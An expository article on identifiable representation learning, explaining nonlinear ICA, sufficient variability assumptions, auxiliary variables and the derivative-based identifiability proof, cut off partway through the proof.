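# Sufficient Variability Assumptions in Identifiable Representation Learning

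## What does it mean to identify latent variables, and why is one fixed distribution not enough?

Identifiable representation learning, a field between statistics and machine learning, studies when observed data determine the hidden variables that generated them. Researchers typically assume that complicated data, such as the pixels of a photograph, depend on a few unobserved quantities, such as the position of an object and the direction of the light. Neural networks are good at finding hidden variables from which they can reconstruct the photographs, but these may not be the position and the light, because a quite different set of variables can reproduce the data equally well.

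Most of the theory grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method that tries to unmix hidden variables by assuming they are independent. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the textbook example, the cocktail party: several people talk at once, each microphone records a blend, and the task is to recover each voice. When the blending is linear, this works under mild conditions. When it is nonlinear, independence alone is far too weak to recover the hidden variables. Most of the positive results of the past decade rely on an additional observed variable, such as time or a class label, and assume that it changes the distributions of the hidden variables in enough different ways. This assumption is called sufficient variability.

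### What counts as recovery

Write $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ for the hidden quantities, the latent variables, and

$$x = g(z)$$

for the data. The mixing function $g$ is unknown, smooth and invertible, so no information gets lost on the way from $z$ to $x$. There may be many more observed coordinates than latent ones, as with pixels. A fitted model has its own mixing function $\hat g$ and its own latent variables $\hat z$, and it fits perfectly when $\hat g(\hat z)$ has the same distribution as $g(z)$.

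*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable when two different parameter values never produce the same distribution of observations. In its coin example, if the parameter is the probability of heads, it can be estimated accurately from enough tosses. But if a computer simulates the coin by drawing a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reporting heads whenever the number is at least zero, the distribution of tosses depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. This model is not identifiable, so neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can distinguish the two.

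The strict definition is too strong for latent variables, because the data do not determine their order. Independence does not determine their scale either, because if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, so are any functions $h_1(z_1)$ and $h_2(z_2)$. For example, it cannot determine whether a variable is a temperature in Celsius, in Fahrenheit or on some nonlinear scale. The usual target is therefore component-wise identifiability, which means recovering each latent variable up to reordering and an invertible function of that variable alone. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) treats the remaining ambiguity as trivial, the nonlinear counterpart of the unknown order and scale in linear ICA.

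To check whether a fitted model meets the target, compare the two sets of latent variables that belong to the same observation. Since $g(z) = x = \hat g(\hat z)$,

$$z = g^{-1}(\hat g(\hat z)) = v(\hat z).$$

The function $v$ is the re-mixing map. Its Jacobian $J_v$, the matrix of partial derivatives, has the entry $\partial z_i / \partial \hat z_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$: how far the true variable $z_i$ moves when the estimate $\hat z_j$ moves a little. Under component-wise identifiability each $z_i$ depends on exactly one $\hat z_j$, and no two of them share the same one. So $J_v$ has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column, in the same places at every point. For two variables recovered in swapped order it looks like

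$$J_v = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & v_1'(\hat z_2) \\ v_2'(\hat z_1) & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Song (2026), in *Sequence Model 2*, describes the target Jacobian as a permutation matrix. This is correct about which entries are non-zero, but those entries need not equal 1 or be constant. For example, $z_1 = \hat z_2 + \hat z_2^3$ gives the entry $1 + 3\hat z_2^2$. Identifiability proofs in this literature mostly consist of showing that every perfectly fitting model has a Jacobian with this pattern of non-zero entries.

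### Rotating two Gaussian variables

The simplest failure needs only two latent variables, both standard Gaussian and independent. Their joint density,

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right),$$

depends only on the distance from the origin. Turn the plane through an angle $\theta$:

$$\hat z_1 = \cos\theta \, z_1 + \sin\theta \, z_2, \qquad \hat z_2 = -\sin\theta \, z_1 + \cos\theta \, z_2.$$

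The density doesn't change, so $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are again two independent standard Gaussians. A model that uses them, and whose mixing function first undoes the rotation and then applies $g$, generates exactly the right data. Yet

$$J_v = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

has four non-zero entries unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees. At 45 degrees each estimate is an equal blend of both true variables.

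Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, stresses that this exception is not an artefact of the proofs. It also arises outside textbook statistics. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti point out that variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, two popular kinds of neural network that turn random latent variables into realistic data, usually start from such Gaussians.

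### The cross-derivative test, and why linear mixing escapes

Are other distributions as fragile? Answering that takes a test for independence that works on the density itself. If the latent variables are independent, their joint density is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(z) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p_i(z_i).$$

Differentiating $\log p$ with respect to $z_i$ leaves only the $i$-th term's derivative, which does not depend on any other variable $z_j$. The cross-derivative $\partial^2 \log p / \partial z_i \partial z_j$ is therefore zero everywhere.

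A finer version concerns one pair at a time. Suppose $z_i$ and $z_j$ are independent once all the other variables are known. The density then splits into two factors, one without $z_j$ and one without $z_i$, so

$$\log p(z) = a(z \text{ without } z_j) + b(z \text{ without } z_i).$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_i$ removes $b$, and differentiating with respect to $z_j$ removes what remains of $a$. The converse also holds. If the cross-derivative vanishes everywhere, then $\partial \log p / \partial z_i$ doesn't depend on $z_j$, so integrating it over $z_i$ gives the same two-part sum. Lin (1997) proved this equivalence in *Factorizing Multivariate Function Classes*, and *Inference via low-dimensional couplings* (2017) gives the version for conditional independence. The equivalence requires the density to be smooth and strictly positive, and the cross-derivative to vanish at every point.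 For a Gaussian distribution, the cross-derivatives are, up to sign, the entries of the inverse covariance matrix, as *Generalized Precision Matrix for Scalable Estimation of Nonparametric Markov Networks* (2023) notes.

Now take two independent latent variables of any shape, with log-densities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and let the mixing be linear. A standard preprocessing step, which makes the data uncorrelated with unit variance, leaves only a rotation (perhaps with a reflection) undetermined. Apply the rotation above and compute the cross-derivative in the new coordinates:

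$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial \hat z_1 \partial \hat z_2} = \sin\theta \cos\theta \,\bigl( q_2''(z_2) - q_1''(z_1) \bigr).$$

The rotated variables are independent only if this expression is zero everywhere. That requires either that $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps variables or flips signs, or that $q_1''(z_1) = q_2''(z_2)$ for all values of $z_1$ and $z_2$. In the second case, the left side depends only on $z_1$ and the right side only on $z_2$, so both are constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both variables must be Gaussian. One non-Gaussian variable is therefore enough to rule out every misleading rotation.

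This is a two-variable version of a proof that Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti give for any $n$. The general result behind it, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of the 1950s, does not require smooth densities. In the version given in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024), two nontrivial linear combinations of independent variables can be independent only if all the variables are Gaussian.

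### Darmois's construction

With nonlinear mixing that protection disappears. Georges Darmois had the key construction in 1952, and Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised it in 1999. Take any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a joint density, and set

$$\hat z_1 = x_1, \qquad \hat z_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The second formula is the conditional distribution function of $x_2$ given $x_1$. Any continuous variable put through its own distribution function becomes uniform between 0 and 1, so $\hat z_2$ is uniform given any value of $x_1$. Its distribution therefore doesn't depend on $x_1$, which means $\hat z_2$ and $x_1$ are independent.

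Suppose we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so height and percentile are independent, and together they determine the weight. We could equally have kept weight and replaced height with its percentile among people of equal weight. The variables in each pair are independent, and each pair reproduces the data exactly, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this an "absurd case", because any observed variable could be taken as a latent one if independence is the only requirement. For example, if a microphone records $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two voices, the recording itself could be taken as one of the voices.

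For more variables the recipe repeats, and each new estimate is the distribution function of $x_i$ given $x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}$. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), which retells the 1999 proof, compares this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular by removing from each one its components along the earlier ones. One can get infinitely many other solutions by reordering the observed variables or transforming them first. In his list of *Publications*, Hyvärinen sums up the 1999 result as "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction gives independent components even when the true latent variables are dependent. A flexible enough function can always produce independent components from a single distribution, so finding them is not evidence of having recovered the true latent variables.

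Knowing the latent distributions doesn't help as non-Gaussianity did in the linear case, because a function of one variable alone can give that variable any continuous distribution. Gresele and colleagues describe a counterexample that works for every independent distribution. It converts each $z_i$ to a Gaussian through its distribution function, rotates the resulting vector, and converts each coordinate back. The result has exactly the same distribution as $z$, but its coordinates mix the original variables. The ambiguity caused by rotating Gaussian variables therefore arises in every nonlinear problem, whatever the distributions of the latent variables.

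A linear unmixing has a single rotation angle, which must make the cross-derivative vanish at every point of the space. A nonlinear function can rotate and stretch by different amounts at different points, which gives it enough freedom to satisfy the same equations everywhere. We can limit this freedom by restricting the mixing function or by requiring independence under more than one distribution.

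### An auxiliary variable

An auxiliary variable $u$ is an observed quantity on which the distribution of the latent variables depends, while the mixing function stays the same. At the cocktail party, $u$ could be the minute of the recording: people grow louder or fall silent, but the microphones and the walls stay where they are. It could also be a class label attached to each image, or the index of the hospital that supplied a scan. The data that share one value of $u$ form an environment. The standard assumption is then conditional independence,

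$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(z_i \mid u),$$

so that the cross-derivatives of $\log p(z \mid u)$ vanish for each $u$ separately. Independence over the pooled data doesn't follow. If everyone talks louder after ten o'clock, the voices' volumes rise together over the evening even though the signals are independent within each minute.

The percentile example shows why the extra variable helps. If the percentiles are computed from one country's population and the same table is applied in another country where tall people are heavier for their height, the tall will tend to land in the upper percentiles, and the supposed latent variable will depend on height again. In general, Darmois's construction gives independent outputs for the distribution it was built from, but not for a different one. A false solution survives only if the same function produces independent outputs in every environment.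 The number of constraints is therefore multiplied by the number of environments, which Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti offer as the intuition for the positive results.

More environments are not always enough, though. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent Gaussians with mean zero and a shared variance that changes across environments. The rotation leaves them independent in every environment, so adding more such environments does not rule it out. The distributions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ have to change in different ways, and sufficient variability is the formal condition for that.

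### Causal graphs, Markov networks and interventions

Many quantities worth recovering are not independent even within one environment, because some cause others. Consider a lawn with four variables: rainfall $R$, minutes of watering $W$ by a sprinkler on a timer, soil moisture $M$ and grass growth $G$. Rain and watering both affect moisture, and moisture affects growth. A causal graph draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, here $R \to M \leftarrow W$ and $M \to G$. Such graphs contain no cycles, hence the usual name directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The joint density becomes a product with one factor per variable, each given its direct causes:

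$$p(R, W, M, G) = p(R)\, p(W)\, p(M \mid R, W)\, p(G \mid M).$$

A Markov network is an undirected graph that joins two variables when they remain dependent given all the others. By the test above, this happens when their cross-derivative is not zero everywhere. *Nonparametric estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) gives the example of photographs, where it is natural to assume that a pixel depends on the rest of the image only through the pixels around it. In the lawn example, no factor contains both rainfall and growth, so the two are independent once the moisture is known, and the network has no edge between them.

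The Markov network does have an edge between rainfall and watering, even though the timer ignores the weather, because if the soil is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. If $M = R + W + \text{noise}$ with standard Gaussian noise, then $\log p(M \mid R, W)$ is $-\tfrac12 (M - R - W)^2$ plus a constant, and its cross-derivative in $R$ and $W$ is $-1$. Joining all causes of a common effect in this way and then dropping the arrowheads turns a causal graph into its moral graph. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, prove that the Markov network never has an edge the moral graph lacks. It can have fewer edges when two influences cancel exactly. The faithfulness assumption excludes such cancellations, so under it the two graphs are the same. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*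 (2026) also relies on this result.

An intervention changes how one variable is generated and leaves the other factors unchanged. A soft intervention alters how the variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing the dependence. For example, if someone digs sand into the lawn so that half the rain drains away, moisture becomes $M = \tfrac12 R + W + \text{noise}$. The cross-derivative of rainfall and watering changes from $-1$ to $-\tfrac12$, and every edge of the network remains. A hard intervention removes the variable's dependence on its causes. A randomised medical trial does this by using a coin flip, instead of the patient's condition, to decide who gets the drug. On the lawn, it would require a roof and a controller that sets the moisture to randomly chosen levels. Some $\tilde p(M)$ then replaces the factor $p(M \mid R, W)$, the three edges among rainfall, watering and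 moisture disappear, and only the edge between moisture and growth remains. Two lawns that nobody has experimented on, one on clay and one on sand, will normally differ as if by a soft intervention.

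## What do conditional independence and sufficient variability require of the data?

In 2019 Hyvärinen and colleagues turned the idea of comparing environments into a general theorem. They assume conditional independence, which they write as

$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(z_i, u).$$

The log-density $q_i$ of $z_i$ given $u$ can have any smooth shape, and may differ from one latent variable to the next. The auxiliary variable $u$ can be a single number, such as time, or a long vector. Both the mixing function $g$ and its inverse need continuous second derivatives.

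Conditional independence can hold even if $u$ has no effect, and Darmois's construction then works as before, so the theorem also needs a condition on how $u$ changes the functions $q_i$.

### The Assumption of Variability

Pick a point $z$ and a value of $u$. For each latent variable, write down the slope of its log-density at that point (the first derivative) and the curvature (the second derivative). With $n$ latent variables this gives a list of $2n$ numbers:

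$$w(z,u) = \left( \frac{\partial q_1}{\partial z_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial q_n}{\partial z_n}, \; \frac{\partial^2 q_1}{\partial z_1^2}, \dots, \frac{\partial^2 q_n}{\partial z_n^2} \right).$$

The Assumption of Variability is that for every point $z$ there are $2n+1$ values of the auxiliary variable, $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_{2n}$, for which the $2n$ difference vectors

$$w(z,u_1) - w(z,u_0), \;\; \dots, \;\; w(z,u_{2n}) - w(z,u_0)$$

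are linearly independent. This means that no difference vector is a weighted sum of the others, so together they reach every direction of a $2n$-dimensional space. With ten latent variables, $u$ needs at least 21 distinct values.

Each latent variable contributes two numbers, the slope and curvature of $q_i$, because both matter when the re-mixing map $v$ is nonlinear. When we rewrite the log-density in the estimated variables $\hat z$ and take a cross-derivative, the curvature is multiplied by first derivatives of $v$ and the slope by a second derivative of $v$. The proof needs $2n$ independent equations to force all $2n$ multipliers to zero.

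Subtracting the log-density at the baseline $u_0$ cancels any part of a latent variable's log-density that doesn't depend on the environment $u$, however complicated that part is. The assumption calls for $2n+1$ values of $u$ because one serves as the baseline and the other $2n$ are compared with it.

The $2n+1$ values of $u$ may differ from one point $z$ to another, but the condition is still easy to violate. Suppose that at the cocktail party a fan hums all evening at constant loudness. The slope and curvature of its log-density are the same for every $u$, so two of the $2n$ entries are zero in every difference vector, and the vectors cannot span the space. The condition also fails for the earlier pair of zero-mean Gaussians with a shared variance. Every difference vector is then a multiple of $(z_1, z_2, 1, 1)$, so a thousand environments give no more linearly independent vectors than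 two.

Hyvärinen and colleagues regard this as the only assumption in their theorem that is neither weak nor natural. They require $u$ to have a "sufficiently strong and diverse effect" on the distributions of the latent variables. The theorem establishes component-wise identifiability, given infinite data and a flexible enough neural network.

### From time segments to arbitrary auxiliary variables

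The condition began as a statement about recordings whose statistics drift. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a time series into segments and trained a neural network to guess which segment each data point came from. To guess well, the network has to represent how the segments' distributions differ. In their main theorem, the log-density of latent variable $i$ in segment $\tau$ is

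$$\log p_\tau(z_i) = \lambda_i(\tau)\, T(z_i) - \log Z_i(\tau),$$

where $T$ is a fixed function, $\lambda_i(\tau)$ is a number that changes from segment to segment, and $Z_i$ makes the density integrate to one. With $T(z) = -z^2/2$, for example, $\lambda_i$ sets the variance of a Gaussian. They required the matrix of differences $\lambda_i(\tau) - \lambda_i(1)$ to have rank $n$, which takes at least $n+1$ segments. The network then recovers the functions $T(z_i)$ up to a linear mixing. The method can tolerate a humming fan: if some latent variables never change, a network with fewer outputs recovers those that do.

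A year later, *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (Hyvarinen and Morioka, 2017) removed the need for drift. Its latent variables are time series with constant statistics, and the method instead uses the dependence of each value on earlier ones. A network learns to distinguish short windows of the data from windows whose time points have been shuffled. The dependence on the past must be strong enough and must differ in a certain way from the dependence in Gaussian processes.

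The 2019 model covers both cases. It allows for drifting statistics if $u$ is the segment number, and for dependence on the past if $u$ is the previous observation. Letting $u$ include both the previous observation and the time combines the two. Hyvärinen and colleagues train a network to tell true pairs $(x,u)$ from pairs in which $u$ comes from another data point chosen at random, and they don't need the special form of density above.

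Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, brought the idea to variational autoencoders, by replacing the usual Gaussian distribution of the latent variables with one that depends on $u$. They went back to a special form of density, with $k$ changing numbers per latent variable instead of one:

$$p(z_i \mid u) = \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\!\left( \sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\, \lambda_{ij}(u) \right).$$

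Statisticians call this an exponential family of order $k$. The functions $T_{i1}, \dots, T_{ik}$, known as sufficient statistics, are the fixed shapes that $u$ can add to the log-density, and the parameters $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ determine how much of each it adds. Khemakhem and colleagues required $nk+1$ values of $u$, one of them a baseline, for which the $nk$ vectors of parameter differences from the baseline form an invertible matrix. As before, the differences must be linearly independent, but they are differences between parameters, so the condition doesn't refer to any particular point $z$.

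One simulation generated five latent variables in 40 segments of 1,000 points each and mixed them with a neural network. The estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true latent variables, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed to separate latent variables failed. The parameters were drawn at random so that the variability condition would hold, so the simulation supports the theorem but doesn't show how often real data meet the condition.

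When $u$ is continuous, one can differentiate with respect to $u$ instead of subtracting a baseline. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022) did this in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning*, using the previous latent values as $u$. Each slope and each curvature then becomes a function of the past, and these $2n$ functions must be linearly independent. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning*, made a similar assumption under the name "Sufficient Variability" for time series with several layers of latent variables, with further entries for pairs of latent variables that remain dependent. Sipilä, Nordhausen and Taskinen (2025), in *Identifiable Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders for Nonlinear and Nonstationary Spatio-Temporal Blind Source Separation*, applied the version with $nk+1$ values to air pollution and weather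 data, where $u$ encodes place and time.

Work on linear mixing also uses the assumption. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) studies latent variables that may depend on each other and that each environment rescales by its own factors $d_1, \dots, d_n$. Its "sufficient variability of domain scalings" assumption requires a matrix to have full column rank. The matrix has one row per environment and one column for each product of four scaling factors, such as $d_1^4$ or $d_1^2 d_2 d_3$. There must therefore be at least as many environments as products: 5 for two latent variables and 715 for ten.

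### Why order one fails

The order of an exponential family determines whether it can satisfy the 2019 assumption. Differentiate the log-density above once and twice with respect to $z_i$, and subtract the baseline. The terms with $Q_i$ and $Z_i$ disappear, which leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{change in slope} \\ \text{change in curvature} \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bigl( \lambda_{ij}(u) - \lambda_{ij}(u_0) \bigr) \begin{pmatrix} T_{ij}'(z_i) \\ T_{ij}''(z_i) \end{pmatrix}.$$

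If $k=1$, the right-hand side has a single term, so every change is a multiple of the same vector $(T_{i1}', T_{i1}'')$. Each of the $n$ latent variables therefore contributes only one direction, and $n$ directions cannot span $2n$ dimensions, however many environments there are.

If $k$ is at least 2, each latent variable has several vectors $(T_{ij}', T_{ij}'')$. As long as these are not all proportional, they span the plane of slopes and curvatures, and the $n$ planes together span the whole space. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that the Assumption of Variability then holds with probability one if the parameters $\lambda_{ij}$ vary independently over a range of values. A label with only two values would still fail, because it gives only one difference vector.

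### Three Gaussian families

Gaussian variables show how much depends on what exactly changes. Write $\rho_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$ for the inverse variance of $z_i$ and $\eta_i = \mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ for its mean divided by its variance. Both depend on $u$. Up to a term without $z_i$, the log-density is $\eta_i z_i - \tfrac12 \rho_i z_i^2$, so

$$\text{slope} = \eta_i - \rho_i z_i, \qquad \text{curvature} = -\rho_i.$$

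If only the means vary and all variances equal 1, the curvature is $-1$ in every environment. For two latent variables, each difference vector then has the form $(\Delta\mu_1, \Delta\mu_2, 0, 0)$, where $\Delta$ is the change from the baseline. The last two entries are always zero, so the assumption fails.

This time the latent variables cannot be recovered. Suppose three environments have means $(0,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and the data in each form a round cloud in latent space. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves the clouds to $(0,0)$, $(2.1,-2.1)$ and $(2.1,2.1)$, but they are still round, and the rotated variables are still independent within each one. A model with the rotated variables and correspondingly different means therefore fits every environment, however many we add. If the variances are unequal but the same in every environment, we can rescale the variables to unit variance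 before rotating. Khemakhem and colleagues prove the general case with this argument.

The same problem arises with time series. If each latent variable is a function of the past plus Gaussian noise of constant variance, then its distribution given the past is Gaussian with a changing mean and a fixed variance. Yao and colleagues name two unidentifiable cases, additive Gaussian noise and a process in which the past has no influence.

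Now suppose that the means stay at zero and only the variances vary. The slope is $-\rho_i z_i$ and the curvature is $-\rho_i$, so the slope is always $z_i$ times the curvature. Whatever $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ do, the difference vectors are combinations of just two vectors, $(z_1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, z_2, 0, 1)$, and we need four. The assumption fails here as well. But the rotation trick doesn't work any more. Rotating by $\theta$ gives the new variables the covariance

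$$\sin\theta\cos\theta \, (\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2),$$

which is non-zero in any environment where the two variances differ, unless $\theta$ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Failing the assumption is therefore not the same as being unidentifiable, and other theorems do recover the latent variables in this family.

When means and variances both vary, the assumption holds. Five environments are enough for two latent variables. Let both be standard Gaussian in the baseline environment, and change one quantity at a time:

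| What changes | Slope, $z_1$ | Slope, $z_2$ | Curvature, $z_1$ | Curvature, $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of $z_1$ becomes 1 | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Mean of $z_2$ becomes 1 | $0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Variance of $z_1$ becomes ½ | $-z_1$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| Variance of $z_2$ becomes ½ | $0$ | $-z_2$ | $0$ | $-1$ |

The four rows are the difference vectors. The table's determinant is 1 for all $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the rows are linearly independent and the same five environments suffice at every point.

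The theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues on exponential families covers Gaussians with changing mean and variance, although they exclude these as too simple in a remark after it. They argue that the sufficient statistics cannot be linear, because a linear function has zero second derivative. But the family has two sufficient statistics, $z$ and $z^2$, and only the first is linear. The theorem requires only that their vectors of first and second derivatives, $(1, 0)$ and $(2z, 2)$, not be proportional, and they never are. Later authors treat the family as identifiable. Sipilä and colleagues use it as their example of Gaussian latent variables covered by their theorem for order two and above.

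However, changing both the mean and the variance isn't always enough. If a variable's mean is always proportional to its variance, then $\eta_i = \mu_i/\sigma_i^2$ is constant and only $\rho_i$ varies. Slope and curvature are again tied together, and the family is effectively of order one. Such data are plausible, since many quantities fluctuate more when they are larger on average.

### Choosing the auxiliary variable

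The theory does not prescribe a particular $u$. Besides time and class labels, Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest the position of an image patch, the sound or text that accompanies a picture, or the stimulus that a subject saw during a brain scan. But the latent variables must be conditionally independent given $u$, which rules out the most convenient choice, computing $u$ from the observation itself.

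Suppose a microphone records $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent, and we set $u = x_1$. Given $u$, each latent variable is a function of the other. For example, if $u = 10$ and $z_1 = 3$, then $z_2 = 7$. A little noise in $u$ would weaken this dependence without removing it. Rainfall and watering become dependent in the same way once we know how wet the soil is.

More generally, a $u$ that is a function of $x$ adds no information to the distribution of the observations. If such a $u$ made the latent variables identifiable, that distribution alone would be enough to identify them, and Darmois's construction shows that it isn't. The previous observation $x(t-1)$ is a legitimate choice of $u$ because it is not a function of $x(t)$.

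For the same reason, a label that results from the latent variables can make them conditionally dependent. Suppose someone marks photographs of documents as "hard to read" if they have dim light or small print. Among the marked photographs, a brightly lit one must have small print, so light and print size are dependent given the label even if they were independent to begin with. A label that records the room where each photograph was taken doesn't create this problem, because the room influences the light and not the other way round. A safe $u$ normally acts on the latent variables, or at least precedes them.

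### A separate auxiliary variable for each latent variable

So far all latent variables have shared one $u$. Hyvärinen and colleagues mention the special case in which each has its own, so that $q_i$ depends only on $z_i$ and $u_i$. If the $u_i$ are also independent of each other, the latent variables are independent even without conditioning on $u$. Separate auxiliary variables make variability easier to obtain, provided they can vary separately. Changing $u_i$ alone changes only the slope and curvature for $z_i$, as in the table above, so the condition on $2n$-dimensional vectors splits into $n$ small ones. Three suitable values of each $u_i$ are enough.

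Liu (2025), in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*, builds a method on this case without assuming that the auxiliary variables are independent. His requirement, self-sufficiency, is that once we know $u_i$, neither the other latent variables nor their auxiliary variables help to predict $z_i$:

$$p(z \mid u_1, \dots, u_n) = \prod_{i=1}^n p(z_i \mid u_i).$$

Suppose a doctor tends to raise two patients' doses of the same drug at the same time. Their blood pressures move together, but each depends only on the patient's own dose. This restriction is stronger than conditional independence given a shared $u$, which would allow one patient's blood pressure to depend on the other's dose. It is weaker than independence of the two patients, because the doses may be related in any way.

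Liu mainly studies sequences and lets $u_i$ be the rest of the same signal. If we hide one moment of a speaker's voice and guess it from what that speaker said before and after, hearing the other speakers shouldn't improve the guess. For sequences, this requirement is less of a relaxation than it looks. Liu shows that if the density is strictly positive and the condition holds for every signal at every moment, the signals must be independent as whole sequences.

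His variability condition is milder than the one from 2019. For each signal, the cross-derivatives of $\log p(z_{i,t} \mid u_{i,t})$ with respect to the current value and the values at several other times form a vector. The condition requires only that none of these vectors is zero and no two are proportional. This is enough because the same unmixing function must work at every moment, so a false solution would have to distort the context in the same way as the current value. The 2019 theorem does not use this constraint, since it treats $u$ only as an index of environments.

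The difference matters for Gaussian signals. Given the rest of its sequence, each value of a Gaussian signal has a fixed variance and only its mean changes, which is the family that failed above. Liu's condition still holds for two Gaussian signals if each value is a weighted sum of the previous seven plus noise and the two signals have suitably different weights. If the weights are identical, every rotation of the pair is also self-sufficient, so the signals cannot be separated.

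In Liu's experiments the method also worked on speech. After strong nonlinear mixing of three recordings, its estimates had an average correlation of about 0.93 with the originals. The best competing method, which can only undo linear mixing, reached 0.85 to 0.88. None of his experiments used more than three signals.

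## How do derivatives separate the latent variables?

The proof of component-wise identifiability takes six steps and uses only calculus and linear algebra. It compares the true model, with latent variables $z$ and mixing function $g$, to an estimated model, with $\hat z$ and $\hat g$, that fits the data perfectly in every environment. In both models the latent variables are conditionally independent given $u$. The goal is to show that, under the re-mixing map $z = v(\hat z)$, each true variable depends on only one estimated variable.

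### One equation per environment

The first step relates the two densities. Both models give the same distribution of $x$ for each $u$, so $v$ turns the distribution of $\hat z$ given $u$ into that of $z$ given $u$. The density at a point then depends on how much $v$ stretches space there. If $z = 2\hat z$, for example, $z$ spreads over twice the range of $\hat z$, so its density is half as high. With several variables, the absolute determinant of the Jacobian measures the stretching:

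$$\log \hat p(\hat z \mid u) = \log p(v(\hat z) \mid u) + \log |\det J_v(\hat z)|.$$

Conditional independence turns both log-densities into sums. Write $\hat q_j$ for the log-density of $\hat z_j$ given $u$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^n \hat q_j(\hat z_j, u) = \sum_{i=1}^n q_i(v_i(\hat z), u) + \log |\det J_v(\hat z)|.$$

The determinant is the difficult term because it combines all the partial derivatives of $v$. With only one distribution, a false solution can satisfy the equation by stretching space by the right amount at each point, as Darmois's construction does.

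The second step removes the determinant. Neither $g$ nor $\hat g$ depends on $u$, so $v$ doesn't either, and the determinant is the same in every environment. Subtract the equation for a baseline value $u_0$, and write $\Delta$ for the change from the baseline:

$$\sum_{j=1}^n \Delta \hat q_j(\hat z_j) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Delta q_i(v_i(\hat z)).$$

Hyvärinen and colleagues cancel the determinant slightly differently. Their network learns the log-density of $x$ given $u$ minus the log-density of $x$ in the pooled data, and both contain the same determinant. But the pooled latent variables need not be independent, so this leaves a term common to all environments, which they remove by subtracting a baseline.

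The third step is the cross-derivative test. Choose two different estimates, $\hat z_k$ and $\hat z_l$, and differentiate with respect to both. Each term on the left depends on one estimate only, so the left side vanishes. On the right, the chain rule gives

$$0 = \sum_{i=1}^n \left[ \Delta q_i''(z_i)\, J_{ik} J_{il} + \Delta q_i'(z_i)\, \frac{\partial J_{ik}}{\partial \hat z_l} \right],$$

where $J_{ik}$ is the entry of $J_v$ in row $i$ and column $k$ (the derivative of $z_i$ with respect to $\hat z_k$), and $\Delta q_i'$ and $\Delta q_i''$ are the changes in slope and curvature from the Assumption of Variability.

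*Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong and colleagues, 2023) instead differentiate first and subtract afterwards. This gives the same equations but requires third derivatives of $v$, because the determinant already contains first derivatives. Subtracting first requires only second derivatives.

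### Solving for the derivatives of the re-mixing map

The fourth step is to read the result as a linear system. Fix a point $\hat z$, and with it $z = v(\hat z)$. For the chosen pair $k, l$, the unknowns are

$$\alpha_i = J_{ik} J_{il}, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\partial J_{ik}}{\partial \hat z_l}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The $2n$ unknowns are terms in the derivatives of $v$, and they don't depend on the environment. Each environment other than the baseline contributes one equation, whose coefficients are the entries of $w(z,u) - w(z,u_0)$, the difference vector from the assumption. In *Sequence Model 2*, Song lists the changes in slope and curvature as the unknowns, but they are the coefficients. Nobody solves the system on actual data, since the true log-densities are unknown too. The proof only needs to show that zero is the only solution.

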